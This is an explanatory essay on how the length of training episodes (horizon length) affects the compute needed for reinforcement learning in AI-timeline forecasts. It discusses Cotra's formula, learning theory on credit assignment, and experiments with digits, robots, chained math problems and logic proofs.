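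The hope is that this leads to an arms race in general intelligence. In human prehistory, people who were slightly cleverer than their neighbors could win more allies or deceive their enemies, which made intelligence more valuable for everyone else. Cotra cites a small-scale precedent, an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simple simulated world. Over many games, the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

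Because the agents would have to run much faster than people, people could interact with them for only a tiny part of the training.

Cotra also imagined a case without competition, in which a model spends a few subjective years writing a novel or trying to prove a theorem before a person judges the result. She suggested that this might take a few hours of real time. To fit three years into six hours, the model would have to work more than 4,000 times as fast as a person, and all that work would produce a single data point. In practice, someone would surely look at the early chapters before the novel was finished, and most of the ways to shorten the horizon start from the observation that work can be judged partway through.

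### Ways to shorten the horizon

People can often judge an action long before its consequences occur. Cotra compared this to raising small children, who mostly want approval now. Adults approve of homework and tooth-brushing, so children get an immediate reward for things that benefit them years later. Developers can likewise ask people to rate a model's actions, or train the model to imitate experts who already consider the long term.

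This may not take many human ratings. If recognizing a good action takes a smaller network than carrying one out, the developer can train a small reward model on human ratings and use it to score the large model's actions far more often than people could. But the method still depends on human judgment. People can't reward the right first step in a research project if they don't know what it is, and a model that only imitates experts may not become much better than they are.

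Many long-term decisions also consist of short steps of reasoning. Someone might sell a company because the offer is good, and think the offer is good because the company needs many more users and has no promising way to find them. A model could learn each kind of step from quick feedback and combine thousands of steps into a decision. The developer could then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and training its network to predict what the search would choose. This approach should work better where people can explain their reasoning than where they rely on judgment they cannot put into words.

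Some short behaviors may generalize to longer ones without special effort. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on arithmetic problems of increasing size would eventually solve problems of any size, because the natural way to get them all right is to learn the rules. Similarly, natural selection provided feedback about once a generation, yet people can work towards outcomes well beyond their lifetimes. If evolution is a guide to training, this is also evidence that abilities can extend past the horizon they were trained on.

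Developers can also choose their tasks. A venture capitalist's work includes many fairly separate episodes of studying a company and deciding whether to invest, and medicine, law and computer security have similar parts. A model that was superhuman at judging companies could add a lot of value even if it could not maintain a professional relationship for years. Other long tasks need only a few long examples because the behavior is simple, like "keep going left". When the model acts only at the start, as in the five-year investment, the developer does not have to keep running it while waiting for the outcome.

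Cotra expected these methods to work together. Developers might start with work that naturally takes hours or days and find that most of the necessary behavior generalizes from five-minute episodes. A few day-long examples could teach the simple parts of what remained, and human feedback could help with the difficult parts. People could compensate for any weaknesses that were still too expensive to fix.

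All this would take infrastructure and know-how, so she thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She noted that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. Her forecast did not, so its dates were somewhat later than her reasoning implied.

### Where most of the training compute would go

Even if some long episodes are unavoidable, the horizon in the formula is an average over all the training data. Cotra had heard three views of what would use most of the training compute: text prediction, a fixed share of long episodes, or a mixture in which longer examples become steadily rarer. These views differ mainly in how far skills learned from quick feedback carry over to slow tasks. People who expected text prediction to use the most thought that nearly everything would carry over, because a model has to build up widely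 useful concepts to predict what comes next. Those who expected long episodes to use the most thought that nothing else would teach a model to acquire complex skills over months or years.

The mixture assumes that skills partly carry over. Curriculum learning, in which a model moves from easy tasks to harder ones, might produce this partial transfer. The savings from a curriculum are hard to predict, which is one reason *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that forecasters cannot use horizon length in practice to estimate compute. Cotra found that different intuitions about these views explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

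In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Shah gave a reason to expect a short average horizon. A developer could spend nearly all of the compute on pretraining, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the long task that matters. If the fine-tuning takes negligible compute, the average stays short however long the final task is. Shah said this was an important reason for the weight he put on short horizons, and he thought the same was true of Cotra.

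The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how many long episodes fine-tuning takes. GPT-3's pretraining amounted to about 3,000 subjective years, so an extra 1% of compute would have covered 30 one-year episodes, or about 260,000 one-hour episodes. For Cotra's brain-sized model, with 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points of one second each, an extra 1% would cover about 200,000 one-year episodes. That might be plenty, since people learn a profession in far less time, though they start with what evolution gave them. Shah's argument would fail if fine-tuning for long tasks needed at least as much compute as pretraining.

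Shah and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what the term "horizon" applies to. Kokotajlo thought the human brain's horizon was about one second because the brain updates constantly. Shah objected that a horizon is a property of a task, not a learning algorithm. Kokotajlo then quoted Cotra's definition, which is about the data needed during training, and Shah agreed that it fitted Kokotajlo's reading.

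But Shah had a good reason to want a measure that depends on the task. A developer could use the same pretraining for a text summarizer and a personal assistant, and nobody should expect both to reach human level at the same time. Horizon length is the only term in the formula that could plausibly express this difference. If forecasters set it to a few seconds because pretraining takes most of the compute, they need another way to account for how hard the final task is. Otherwise the formula gives the same estimate for both systems, which may be too low for the assistant.

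The two were closer on the numbers. Kokotajlo gave short horizons 50%, medium horizons 20% and long horizons 10%, and Shah gave them about 30%, 40% and 10%. Both thought the long-horizon case even less likely than Cotra did. When Shah put all his weight on short horizons, the median date in his version of the model moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. Kokotajlo got 2031 when he did the same in his version, so their other changes to the model mattered about as much as the horizon.

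## What learning theory says about the cost of long horizons

In Cotra's formula, a longer horizon increases the compute needed for each data point but not the number of data points the model needs. Whether that is right depends partly on credit assignment, which is the problem of working out which actions mattered when one reward follows many of them. If a chess player loses after 40 moves, the result alone doesn't show which move was the mistake.

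### Noise from a shared reward

RL for language models mostly uses policy gradient methods, which assign credit very crudely. The model attempts a task, and the algorithm then makes every action it took more likely if the result was good, or less likely if it was bad. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give a formula in which one episode contributes

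update = R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Here T is the number of actions in the episode, R is the reward, and each g is the change to the parameters that would make the corresponding action more likely. Every action gets the same R, even one that had no effect on the result.

Suppose a model chooses left or right T times, with equal probability, and a single parameter controls how likely it is to go right each time. Then g is +1 for every right and −1 for every left. Only the first choice matters: going right earns 1 and going left earns 0. Developers usually subtract the average reward, which leaves R = +½ or −½. The first action then adds +½ to the update in every episode, because R and g always have the same sign. Each of the other T − 1 actions adds +½ or −½ at random. Those contributions average zero, but their variances add up:

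average update = ½, variance = (T − 1)/4

Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N, so shrinking the noise (the standard deviation) to a tenth of the average update takes 100 × (T − 1) episodes. That is 10,000 episodes if each has 101 actions, and 100,000 if each has 1,001. With ten times as many episodes, each about ten times as long, the total number of actions is about a hundred times larger. Compute grows with the square of the horizon here, so a formula that simply multiplies by the horizon would underestimate it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* likewise cites the growing variance of gradient estimates as the main reason that longer tasks require proportionally more samples.

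The result changes if the reward is the share of choices that went right. Every action then matters a little, and the variance stays below ½ however long the episode is. About 200 episodes are enough at any length, so compute grows only in proportion to T, as in Cotra's formula. The forum comment *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* similarly suggests that learning tic-tac-toe from the total score of 1,000 games would not be much harder than learning it from the result of each game. By this calculation, the number of episodes should be similar, but each episode would contain 1,000 games.

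A learner can also predict the final reward after each action, and credit the action only with the change in the prediction. In the first example, a perfect predictor would give the correct reward as soon as the model made its first choice. Later choices would get no credit or blame, and the noise would disappear. These predictors are called value functions, and they are common in game-playing systems. But according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, they have worked poorly for language models, and plain policy gradients do better.

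### How many episodes the best method needs

The noise calculation applies to one family of methods. Theorists have also studied how many episodes any method would need, mostly in tabular problems, which are small enough for the learner to keep a separate record of every situation. A tabular problem has S situations, A possible actions and T steps per episode. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs to find a strategy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible.

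Older bounds often grew as a power of the episode length. The same forum comment cites a 2018 result by O'Donoghue in which regret, the total reward lost while learning, grows as the episode length to the power 1.5. Some of this growth can come from the choice of units, because if every step can earn a point, a longer episode has more points to lose. Theorists can make episodes of different lengths comparable by capping the total reward of each episode at 1.

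Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, noted that people regarded long horizons as very challenging, yet recent bounds depended on the horizon only superficially. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove that longer horizons require more episodes without those assumptions. Many proofs had assumed, for instance, that no step in a T-step task gives a reward above 1/T, which rules out tasks where a single step gives the whole reward.

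According to *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022), Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed for learning must grow as a power of the episode length, T. Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted this in 2020. They capped only the total reward, and their method needed a number of episodes that grew with the logarithm of T. If T grows from ten steps to ten billion, its logarithm grows only tenfold. Their method took an impractical amount of computation, but Zhang, Ji and Du found an efficient one in 2021.

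Later work removed T from the bound altogether. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did so with a bound that grows exponentially with the number of situations, and Zhang and colleagues reduced this to polynomial growth in 2022. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, then matched the lower limit for one-step problems, apart from a term that matters less as the required accuracy rises.

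| Result | Episodes needed, leaving out constants and minor logarithms |
|---|---|
| Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade, 2020 | polynomial in S, A, 1/ε and log T |
| Zhang, Ji and Du, 2021 | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε) × log T |
| *Settling the Horizon-Dependence*, 2021 | (SA)^O(S) / ε⁵ |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε |
| Lower limit for any method | SA/ε² |

For a problem with ten situations, four actions and ε = 0.1, the lower limit is about 4,000 episodes. The 2021 formula with the logarithm gives about 110,000 for episodes of a million steps, while the 2026 formula gives 64 billion. So in practice, the important step was reducing the dependence on T from a power to a logarithm, and removing the logarithm matters mainly in principle.

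These methods do so well because the learner observes what each action leads to, so a longer episode provides more observations. The learner then calculates the best plan. The proofs treat the reward function as known, so the learner, unlike a policy gradient method, never has to work out from a final score which of a thousand actions mattered.

The result also requires an action to have the same effects whenever the learner takes it in the same situation. If the effects can change at every step, the learner has up to T times as much to learn. Regret then has to grow with the square root of T, so the learner needs T times as many episodes to reach the same accuracy.

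The theorems are also about the number of episodes, and each episode gets longer as the horizon does. Even in this favorable setting, compute grows at least in proportion to the horizon, as in Cotra's formula, so the theorems are no reason to think that long-horizon training would take little compute.

These results are hard to apply to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and an S that large makes the bounds useless as estimates. The model will almost never see the same text twice, so it has to generalize from similar ones, whereas a tabular learner treats each one separately.

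### How much information a reward carries

The philosopher Toby Ord compared long and short horizons by how much information the learner receives in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Because much of the next token is predictable, Ord estimated that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of the run. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for the whole episode.

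The average is exactly one bit only if the model passes half the time. For a pass rate p, it is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an episode is 20,000 tokens long and the pass rate is 10%, a pass carries 3.3 bits of information because it is rare, while a failure carries 0.15. The average is 0.47 bits per episode. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would provide about 60,000 bits, or 130,000 times as much. If the pass rate were 1%, the average would be 0.08 bits and the ratio about 740,000.

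Ord considered episodes of 10,000 to a million tokens realistic for reasoning models and agents. At three-quarters of a word per token and Cotra's reading speed, such episodes last roughly half an hour to two and a half days of subjective time. If the final reward is the only feedback, each episode gives one data point, with a horizon in Cotra's medium range. Noise could make the effective horizon longer.

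Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI researcher John Schulman and colleagues, has a short proof of the limit for policy gradients. The algorithm calculates the direction of each update from the model's own actions, and the reward affects only the number that multiplies this direction. The update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than that number does. At about one bit per episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million episodes, received at most about 5.3 million bits. At Ord's rate, pretraining would provide as much from 1.8 million tokens, or about a dozen novels.

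Yet RL does work on language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that it can produce large gains in as few as ten updates. It attributes this to some bits of information being more useful than others. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every word, including many that have nothing to do with the task, while the reward measures success at the task itself. Ord had raised the same possibility, giving the exact wording of a hasty online comment as an example of information with very little value.

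The post's account is explicitly speculative, but experiments by Morris and colleagues point the same way. They trained a language model with about seven billion parameters on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes in total). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with RL and to 83% with supervised training on written solutions. They suggest that supervised training provides no signal about which features of a solution matter, so the model is trained to reproduce them all. In RL, the features that affect success correlate with the reward, and the effects of the rest cancel out over repeated attempts.

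This advantage is weaker for long tasks, because the rest takes longer to cancel out. In the left-or-right example, the first action always pushed the update the right way, but the number of episodes needed to see this grew with T. Morris and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens in this experiment, so it did not test long episodes. They also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case a tiny adjustment may have brought out a skill the model already had.

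Ord guessed that the shortage of information would mainly limit breadth. RL could make a model excellent at the tasks it practiced, but without the wide range of unplanned abilities that pretraining produced. That would matter a lot for a forecast about transforming the whole economy, since developers might have to train on long episodes again for each new field.

Reinforcement learning can extract more than one bit per episode. Developers can reward partial success, though Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Thinking Machines points out that an algorithm could learn much more by training the model to predict what it observes. The learners in the tabular theorems also use their observations, which is why they need so few episodes.

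### A different "effective horizon"

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) define a task's effective horizon as, roughly, how many steps ahead a learner must search before simple planning finds the best action. This is different from the effective horizon length used in compute-based forecasts.

"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" defines the effective horizon using an algorithm that tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence, the algorithm plays the game to the end m times with random actions and averages the scores. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next step. In a game of T steps with A actions to choose from, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. The effective horizon is k + log_A m, for the workable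 k and m that make it smallest, so the total is T² × A raised to the effective horizon. Raising the effective horizon by one multiplies the number of steps by A, whereas in Cotra's formula each extra second of horizon adds a fixed amount of compute.

Delayed reward alone does not make a task hard by this measure. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is close to one, even if the learner receives all the points at the end, because random play after a good action still scores better on average. If only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode, and the learner may have to try almost every sequence.

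Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 deterministic games and puzzles, in which the same action always has the same result. Among the tasks that each algorithm solved, the number of training steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation with the actual number of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, two standard RL algorithms. For a worst-case bound based on the full episode length, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.15. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst case is about 10²⁵ training steps, but both algorithms solved the task in under 1.5 million.

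The measure was worse at predicting how much adding intermediate rewards would help, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.35. But the main result is good evidence that an episode's length is a poor predictor of how hard it is to learn from.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Pretraining most clearly affects the pass rate. Thinking Machines notes that a policy gradient method learns nothing if the model never earns a reward. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row between two options. Choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, while a pretrained model that gets each choice right 90% of the time succeeds about once in eight. If the task takes 200 choices, the same model succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts. It would need to get each choice right 99% of the time to succeed about once in seven.

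This calculation makes long tasks look too hard if mistakes are reversible, because a longer task gives the model more time to recover from mistakes as well as more chances to make them. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* gives the example of an AI chief executive that hires the wrong person, notices, and hires someone else.

Laidlaw and colleagues included pretraining in their measure for 82 of their tasks by replacing random play with a pretrained policy. They report that the measure accurately predicted how much pretraining changed the number of samples needed to learn. However, their theory covers only deterministic tasks and leaves out generalization, which is most of what a language model gets from pretraining.

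*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that RL can teach a pretrained model skills that are only a few bits away from what it can already do, but could not teach an untrained model language from scratch. Developers therefore often train a model on examples resembling the target task before they start RL. The argument seems plausible, but nobody can calculate in advance how many bits away a new skill is.

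An extra 1% of compute would let Cotra's brain-sized model train on about 200,000 one-year episodes. With pass-or-fail rewards, these could provide at most about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, which is nearly a thousand times the size of the adjustment that taught a model to solve more school mathematics problems. A well-pretrained model might need only a similarly small change to learn a profession over months, or it might need abilities that pretraining does not provide at all. Existing theory does not establish which is true, and experiments that vary the horizon can answer only part of the question.

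## Experiments that vary the horizon and measure the cost

The most direct way to test Cotra's formula is to keep a task the same, lengthen only its horizon, and measure how much more training a model needs. Hilton, Tang and Schulman did this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and found that the training needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Later experiments with robots and language models gave quite different results, partly because they made the task itself longer.

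### Naming digits with misplaced credit

In the toy task, a model sees a randomly chosen digit at each step, names it, and immediately earns 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Its answer has no effect on the next digit, so it never needs to look ahead. Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon artificially, by changing how the training algorithm assigned credit. With a horizon of 1, each reward counted only towards the answer that earned it. With a longer horizon h, it also counted towards all the earlier answers, and at each step back it kept only a fraction γ of its weight:

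γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

At h = 256, the longest horizon tested, γ is about 0.992. An answer given 100 steps before a reward still gets almost half the credit for it, even though the answer did not affect that reward. The longer horizon makes the feedback noisier without making the digits harder to recognize.

Hilton and colleagues first worked out what this should cost. The variance of an update is approximately

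variance = A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

The variance has two terms: A, which is the noise inherent in the task, and the noise from misplaced credit, which is zero when h = 1. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to this variance, so it should be roughly a constant plus a term proportional to h. The researchers then counted how many digits models of various sizes had to label before reaching 99% accuracy. Plotted against h, the counts lay close to a straight line that did not pass through zero. The fit was worse for larger models and short horizons. At the very shortest horizons, the count fell as the horizon grew, and the researchers suspected that poorly tuned settings were the cause.

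Cotra's formula has only the proportional term, without the constant, so a forecaster who uses it to extrapolate from short tasks will overestimate the samples needed for long ones. Suppose a task takes a million samples plus 10,000 for each step of the horizon. It then takes 1.01 million samples at a horizon of 1, 2 million at 100, and 101 million at 10,000. Multiplying the requirement at a horizon of 1 by 10,000 would give 10.1 billion, which is 100 times too high. At very long horizons, doubling the horizon still nearly doubles the number of samples needed. Hilton and colleagues did not know whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough to make the constant negligible.

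They also asked whether the horizon changes how cost grows with model size. Scores are a poor yardstick for this, because they can rise quickly at one level of skill and slowly at another. In the shooting game StarPilot, for example, it takes some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with what they called intrinsic performance, which is the least compute that a model of any size in the same family needs to reach that score. Measured this way, performance I followed a power law in the number of parameters N and the number of interactions with the environment E:

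I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

The other symbols are fitted constants. The law implies that the best model size for a given compute budget is a power of that budget. Lengthening the horizon mostly shifted this relationship towards more compute by changing the coefficient rather than the exponent, as Cotra had assumed. The exponent fell somewhat at long horizons, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to the larger models not having trained for long enough. The evidence for a constant exponent is therefore weaker than the evidence for the straight line.

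The same law held for three simple video games and a one-on-one version of Dota 2, but with very different coefficients. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of 1. The difference in horizon is a plausible reason, but the two tasks also differ in almost every other way.

The main limitation of the digit experiment is that every answer earned a reward. Cotra's effective horizon length also covers rewards that are rare or noisy. Hilton and colleagues left these out, along with the need to explore, and warned that they might change exponents as well as coefficients. An agent that works for days and gets one verdict at the end is closer to the left-or-right example in which only the first choice matters and compute grew with the square of the horizon. The experiment does show that compute need not grow more than proportionally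 with the horizon when rewards stay frequent.

### One exponent for every task

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI, examines the wider claim behind the formula, that training compute is proportional to the horizon times some power of the model's size, with the same power for every task. Villalobos cites as support theoretical results for simple networks and the careful measurement by Hoffmann and colleagues for language, which both suggest that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. But researchers have measured very different exponents on other tasks.

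Those differences matter a lot in a forecast. The exponents that Hilton and colleagues fitted imply that data grows as model size to a power between 0.25 and 1.5, depending on the task. A model 100,000 times larger would need from 18 times to 30 million times as much data. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the midpoints of Cotra's short and long horizons. Villalobos thought the measurements were too noisy to refute the hypothesis, and still considered direct proportion more likely than not. Hilton and colleagues thought careful measurement might give the same exponent for every task.

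Villalobos proposed estimating the compute for each phase of training from that phase's own horizon, which avoids part of this problem. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then trains it on a million episodes, each a million tokens long (about two and a half days of subjective time). The episodes add a trillion tokens, or 10%. Applying the longer horizon to all of the training data would multiply the compute by about a million. Under his proposal, the estimate depends on how many long episodes a pretrained model needs, which Villalobos had not measured. He suggested training models on one concrete task with several methods, or with rewards that arrive after different delays.

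### Robots that learn from recordings

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether more data is enough to solve long tasks. They studied offline RL, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of from its own attempts. The simulated tasks were moving eight cubes into place, solving puzzles in which pressing one button changes others, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The recordings contained up to a billion steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount, and showed robots doing random things such as picking up cubes and pressing buttons.

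None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four scored zero on the eight-cube task. The same methods generally improved with more data on shorter versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recordings were not the problem. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but did not master them.

Park and colleagues blamed the way these methods estimate the value of an action. A one-step method bases each estimate on its estimate for the next state, which depends in turn on the one after it, and so on to the end of the task, so errors build up. They tested this on combination locks with up to 4,096 states, in which one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. A method that looked 64 steps ahead needed a chain of only about 64 estimates to cover the longest lock, and its performance fell more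 slowly as locks got longer. The one-step method made much larger errors, especially far from the goal, and neither larger networks nor different settings helped much.

On the robot tasks, they shortened the horizon in two ways. Some methods estimated values 25 or 50 steps ahead. Others split the work between a policy that picks a subgoal and one that carries it out. Their own method, SHARSA, did both. These are the average success rates with a billion steps of data:

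| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, a standard method with one-step values | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| The same method with 25- or 50-step values | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation with subgoals | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |

Longer value estimates raised SAC+BC's success rate in the maze from 5% to 82% after a fifth of the training. The improvement on the puzzles is impressive, but the title overstates the result for the cubes, where SHARSA's success rate was 36% with 100 million steps of data and only 21% with a billion.

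This is weak evidence about language models, which mostly learn from their own fresh attempts. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park notes that policy gradient methods suffer much less from accumulating errors, though their updates are noisier. He also writes that most ways of shortening the horizon help only by a constant factor. They can also discard necessary information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a learner sees only short segments, a good strategy and a bad one can look identical even with unlimited data. For an agent that works for days, the robot experiments mainly show that collecting more long recordings may not help if the learning method handles long delays badly.

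### Chains of school mathematics problems

Language models start with skills that these robots lacked, so training on short problems might prepare them for longer ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *H1* using Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters. They joined problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, so that each answer supplied a number for the next. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. The model earned a reward only if the final answer was correct.

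They trained the model first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, and compared this curriculum with other methods that used the same compute. These are the percentages of new chains that the model solved:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
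| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Random mix of one to five | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

The model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5% of pairs if its mistakes on different problems were independent. It solved only 35.1% of pairs, and practice on single problems barely changed that. Motwani and colleagues concluded that long chains need skills that short problems do not teach, such as keeping track of earlier results. The curriculum taught some of these skills, and some of those carried over to chains longer than any in training.

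They argue that training on long chains alone fails because the model gets too few rewards. The chance of getting every step right shrinks exponentially as chains get longer, so the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially. With a curriculum, the model has nearly mastered the earlier steps before it meets a new one, so it still earns rewards, and in their analysis the amount of training needed grows only as a power of the length. The proof assumes that each position in the chain requires a separate skill and that the model does not forget earlier skills.

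The training also improved performance on some ordinary tests. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after RL on single problems. Accuracy on logic puzzles roughly doubled, while accuracy on geometry puzzles fell slightly. Motwani and colleagues could also replace some long chains with short ones and reach similar accuracy, but this took more compute. These results are encouraging for developers who have few long tasks, but even the best model failed on nine out of ten chains of five problems, and such a chain would take a person only minutes.

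### Deeper logic problems

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured more precisely how much training longer reasoning requires. They generated logic problems with invented words, such as "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", and asked which of four statements followed from the facts. They varied the depth of the proof (the number of steps from the facts to the conclusion) and the kinds of logical rules it used. For each combination, they trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, until it answered 90% of new problems correctly.

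The number of training steps grew as a power of the depth, and the exponent depended on the rules. Each row of this table adds a kind of rule to those in the rows above:

| Rules | Exponent, training steps | Exponent, FLOP | FLOP when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| If–then | 1.05 | 1.44 | × 2.7 |
| And | 1.67 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| Not | 1.77 | 2.26 | × 4.8 |
| Or | 2.11 | 2.62 | × 6.1 |
| For all | 2.60 | 3.12 | × 8.7 |

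All the FLOP exponents are above 1, so the compute required grew faster than proof depth even for the simplest rules. With the full set of rules, making proofs ten times deeper would take about 1,300 times as much compute if the trend continued. But Wang and colleagues tested that set only up to a depth of 14, compared with 96 for if–then rules.

But proof depth is not the same as Cotra's horizon. With the full set of rules, the total number of tokens the model wrote in training grew with an exponent of 2.97, only a little above the 2.60 for training steps, which implies that doubling the depth made a typical attempt only about 30% longer. Most of the extra tokens came from needing many more attempts, because deeper proofs are harder to find. In Cotra's formula, this would change the number of data points rather than the length of each one. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that the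 number of data points stays fixed as tasks get longer, but its exponents should not be applied directly to hours or days of work.

The order of training mattered here too. For problems with "and" rules, the exponent for training steps was 2.36 when the model saw only the deepest problems, 1.70 with an even mix, and 1.33 with a curriculum. With the full set of rules, a curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30.

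Models also solved problems deeper than those in their training, up to a point. Among the models trained with the full set of rules, the two trained on the deepest proofs did no better than random guessing at about three times their training depth. Training on the hardest logic problems also raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and science tests from 49.4% to 60.1%, while training on the simplest ones gave much smaller gains that soon leveled off. So the kind of reasoning a model is trained on may matter more for transfer than the length of that reasoning.

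### From short tasks to long ones

Agents that act on a computer show the same partial transfer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model trained to imitate four-step workflows completed 5 out of 20 eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones. Models trained on examples of the same length as the test workflows completed almost all of them, so the longer workflows were probably not too hard for such models. The experiment did not test whether the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, would have transferred better.

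A larger model did improve slightly on longer tasks. *T1* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model with RL on tasks in a computer terminal. The model's score on a standard benchmark of such tasks rose from 49.4% to 59.9%, while its average reward on a benchmark of longer terminal tasks rose from 23.6 to 25.4.

Developers who train on long tasks directly often run short of successful attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a four-billion-parameter model on a set of hard problems. When only final success was rewarded, about 0.2% of the model's attempts could be used for training. The paper's proposed method raised this to about 95%.

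Many developers therefore lengthen the tasks in stages. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports training research agents on episodes with more than 75 tool calls and up to about 128,000 tokens, or seven to eight hours of subjective time. Extending the usual method was inefficient because an untrained agent wasted most of a long, compute-intensive episode. The developers first trained the agent to match a stronger model, then gradually lengthened the episodes. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) similarly trained an agent on thousands of long examples from a leading model before using RL with longer and longer time limits. In both projects the agents learned skills from an existing model, so the resources used in the projects do not include everything needed to produce those skills.

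Long episodes also require extra compute that Cotra's formula leaves out. Most language models compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so each token takes more compute as the text grows. For very long texts, total compute grows with the square of the length. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) proposes avoiding this by having the model reason for a limited time, summarize its progress, and continue from the summary. The developer trains only on the short stretches. For a text of ten equal stretches, the comparisons take 100 times as much compute as for one stretch if the model processes the whole text at once, but only ten times as much if it processes each stretch separately. The saving depends on the summaries keeping the information the model needs later.

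### Additive, steep or avoidable costs

Depending on the experiment, a longer horizon seems to add training in proportion to its length, raise the amount of training needed steeply, or add little because skills learned on short tasks carry over. Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers changed. Hilton and colleagues changed only how far back the algorithm assigned credit. Wang and colleagues made the problems harder, and Motwani and colleagues also made success rarer. A real task that lasts for days would probably involve all three changes, so the training needed to learn it from scratch could grow much faster than the horizon.

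According to the analysis by Motwani and colleagues, the amount of training needed when using only the longest problems should grow exponentially with problem length, yet Wang and colleagues trained on only the deepest proofs and found a power law. A likely reason is that their model chose between four statements, so a guess earned a reward a quarter of the time, whereas a guess at the last number in a chain of mathematics problems is almost never right. Mixing lengths also worked well for the logic problems but very badly for the chains. The number of problems may explain this difference, since Wang and colleagues typically used 100,000 for each run and Motwani and colleagues used only 200 for each length. Mixed training also left the chain-solving model worse than before training, which suggests a problem with that run.

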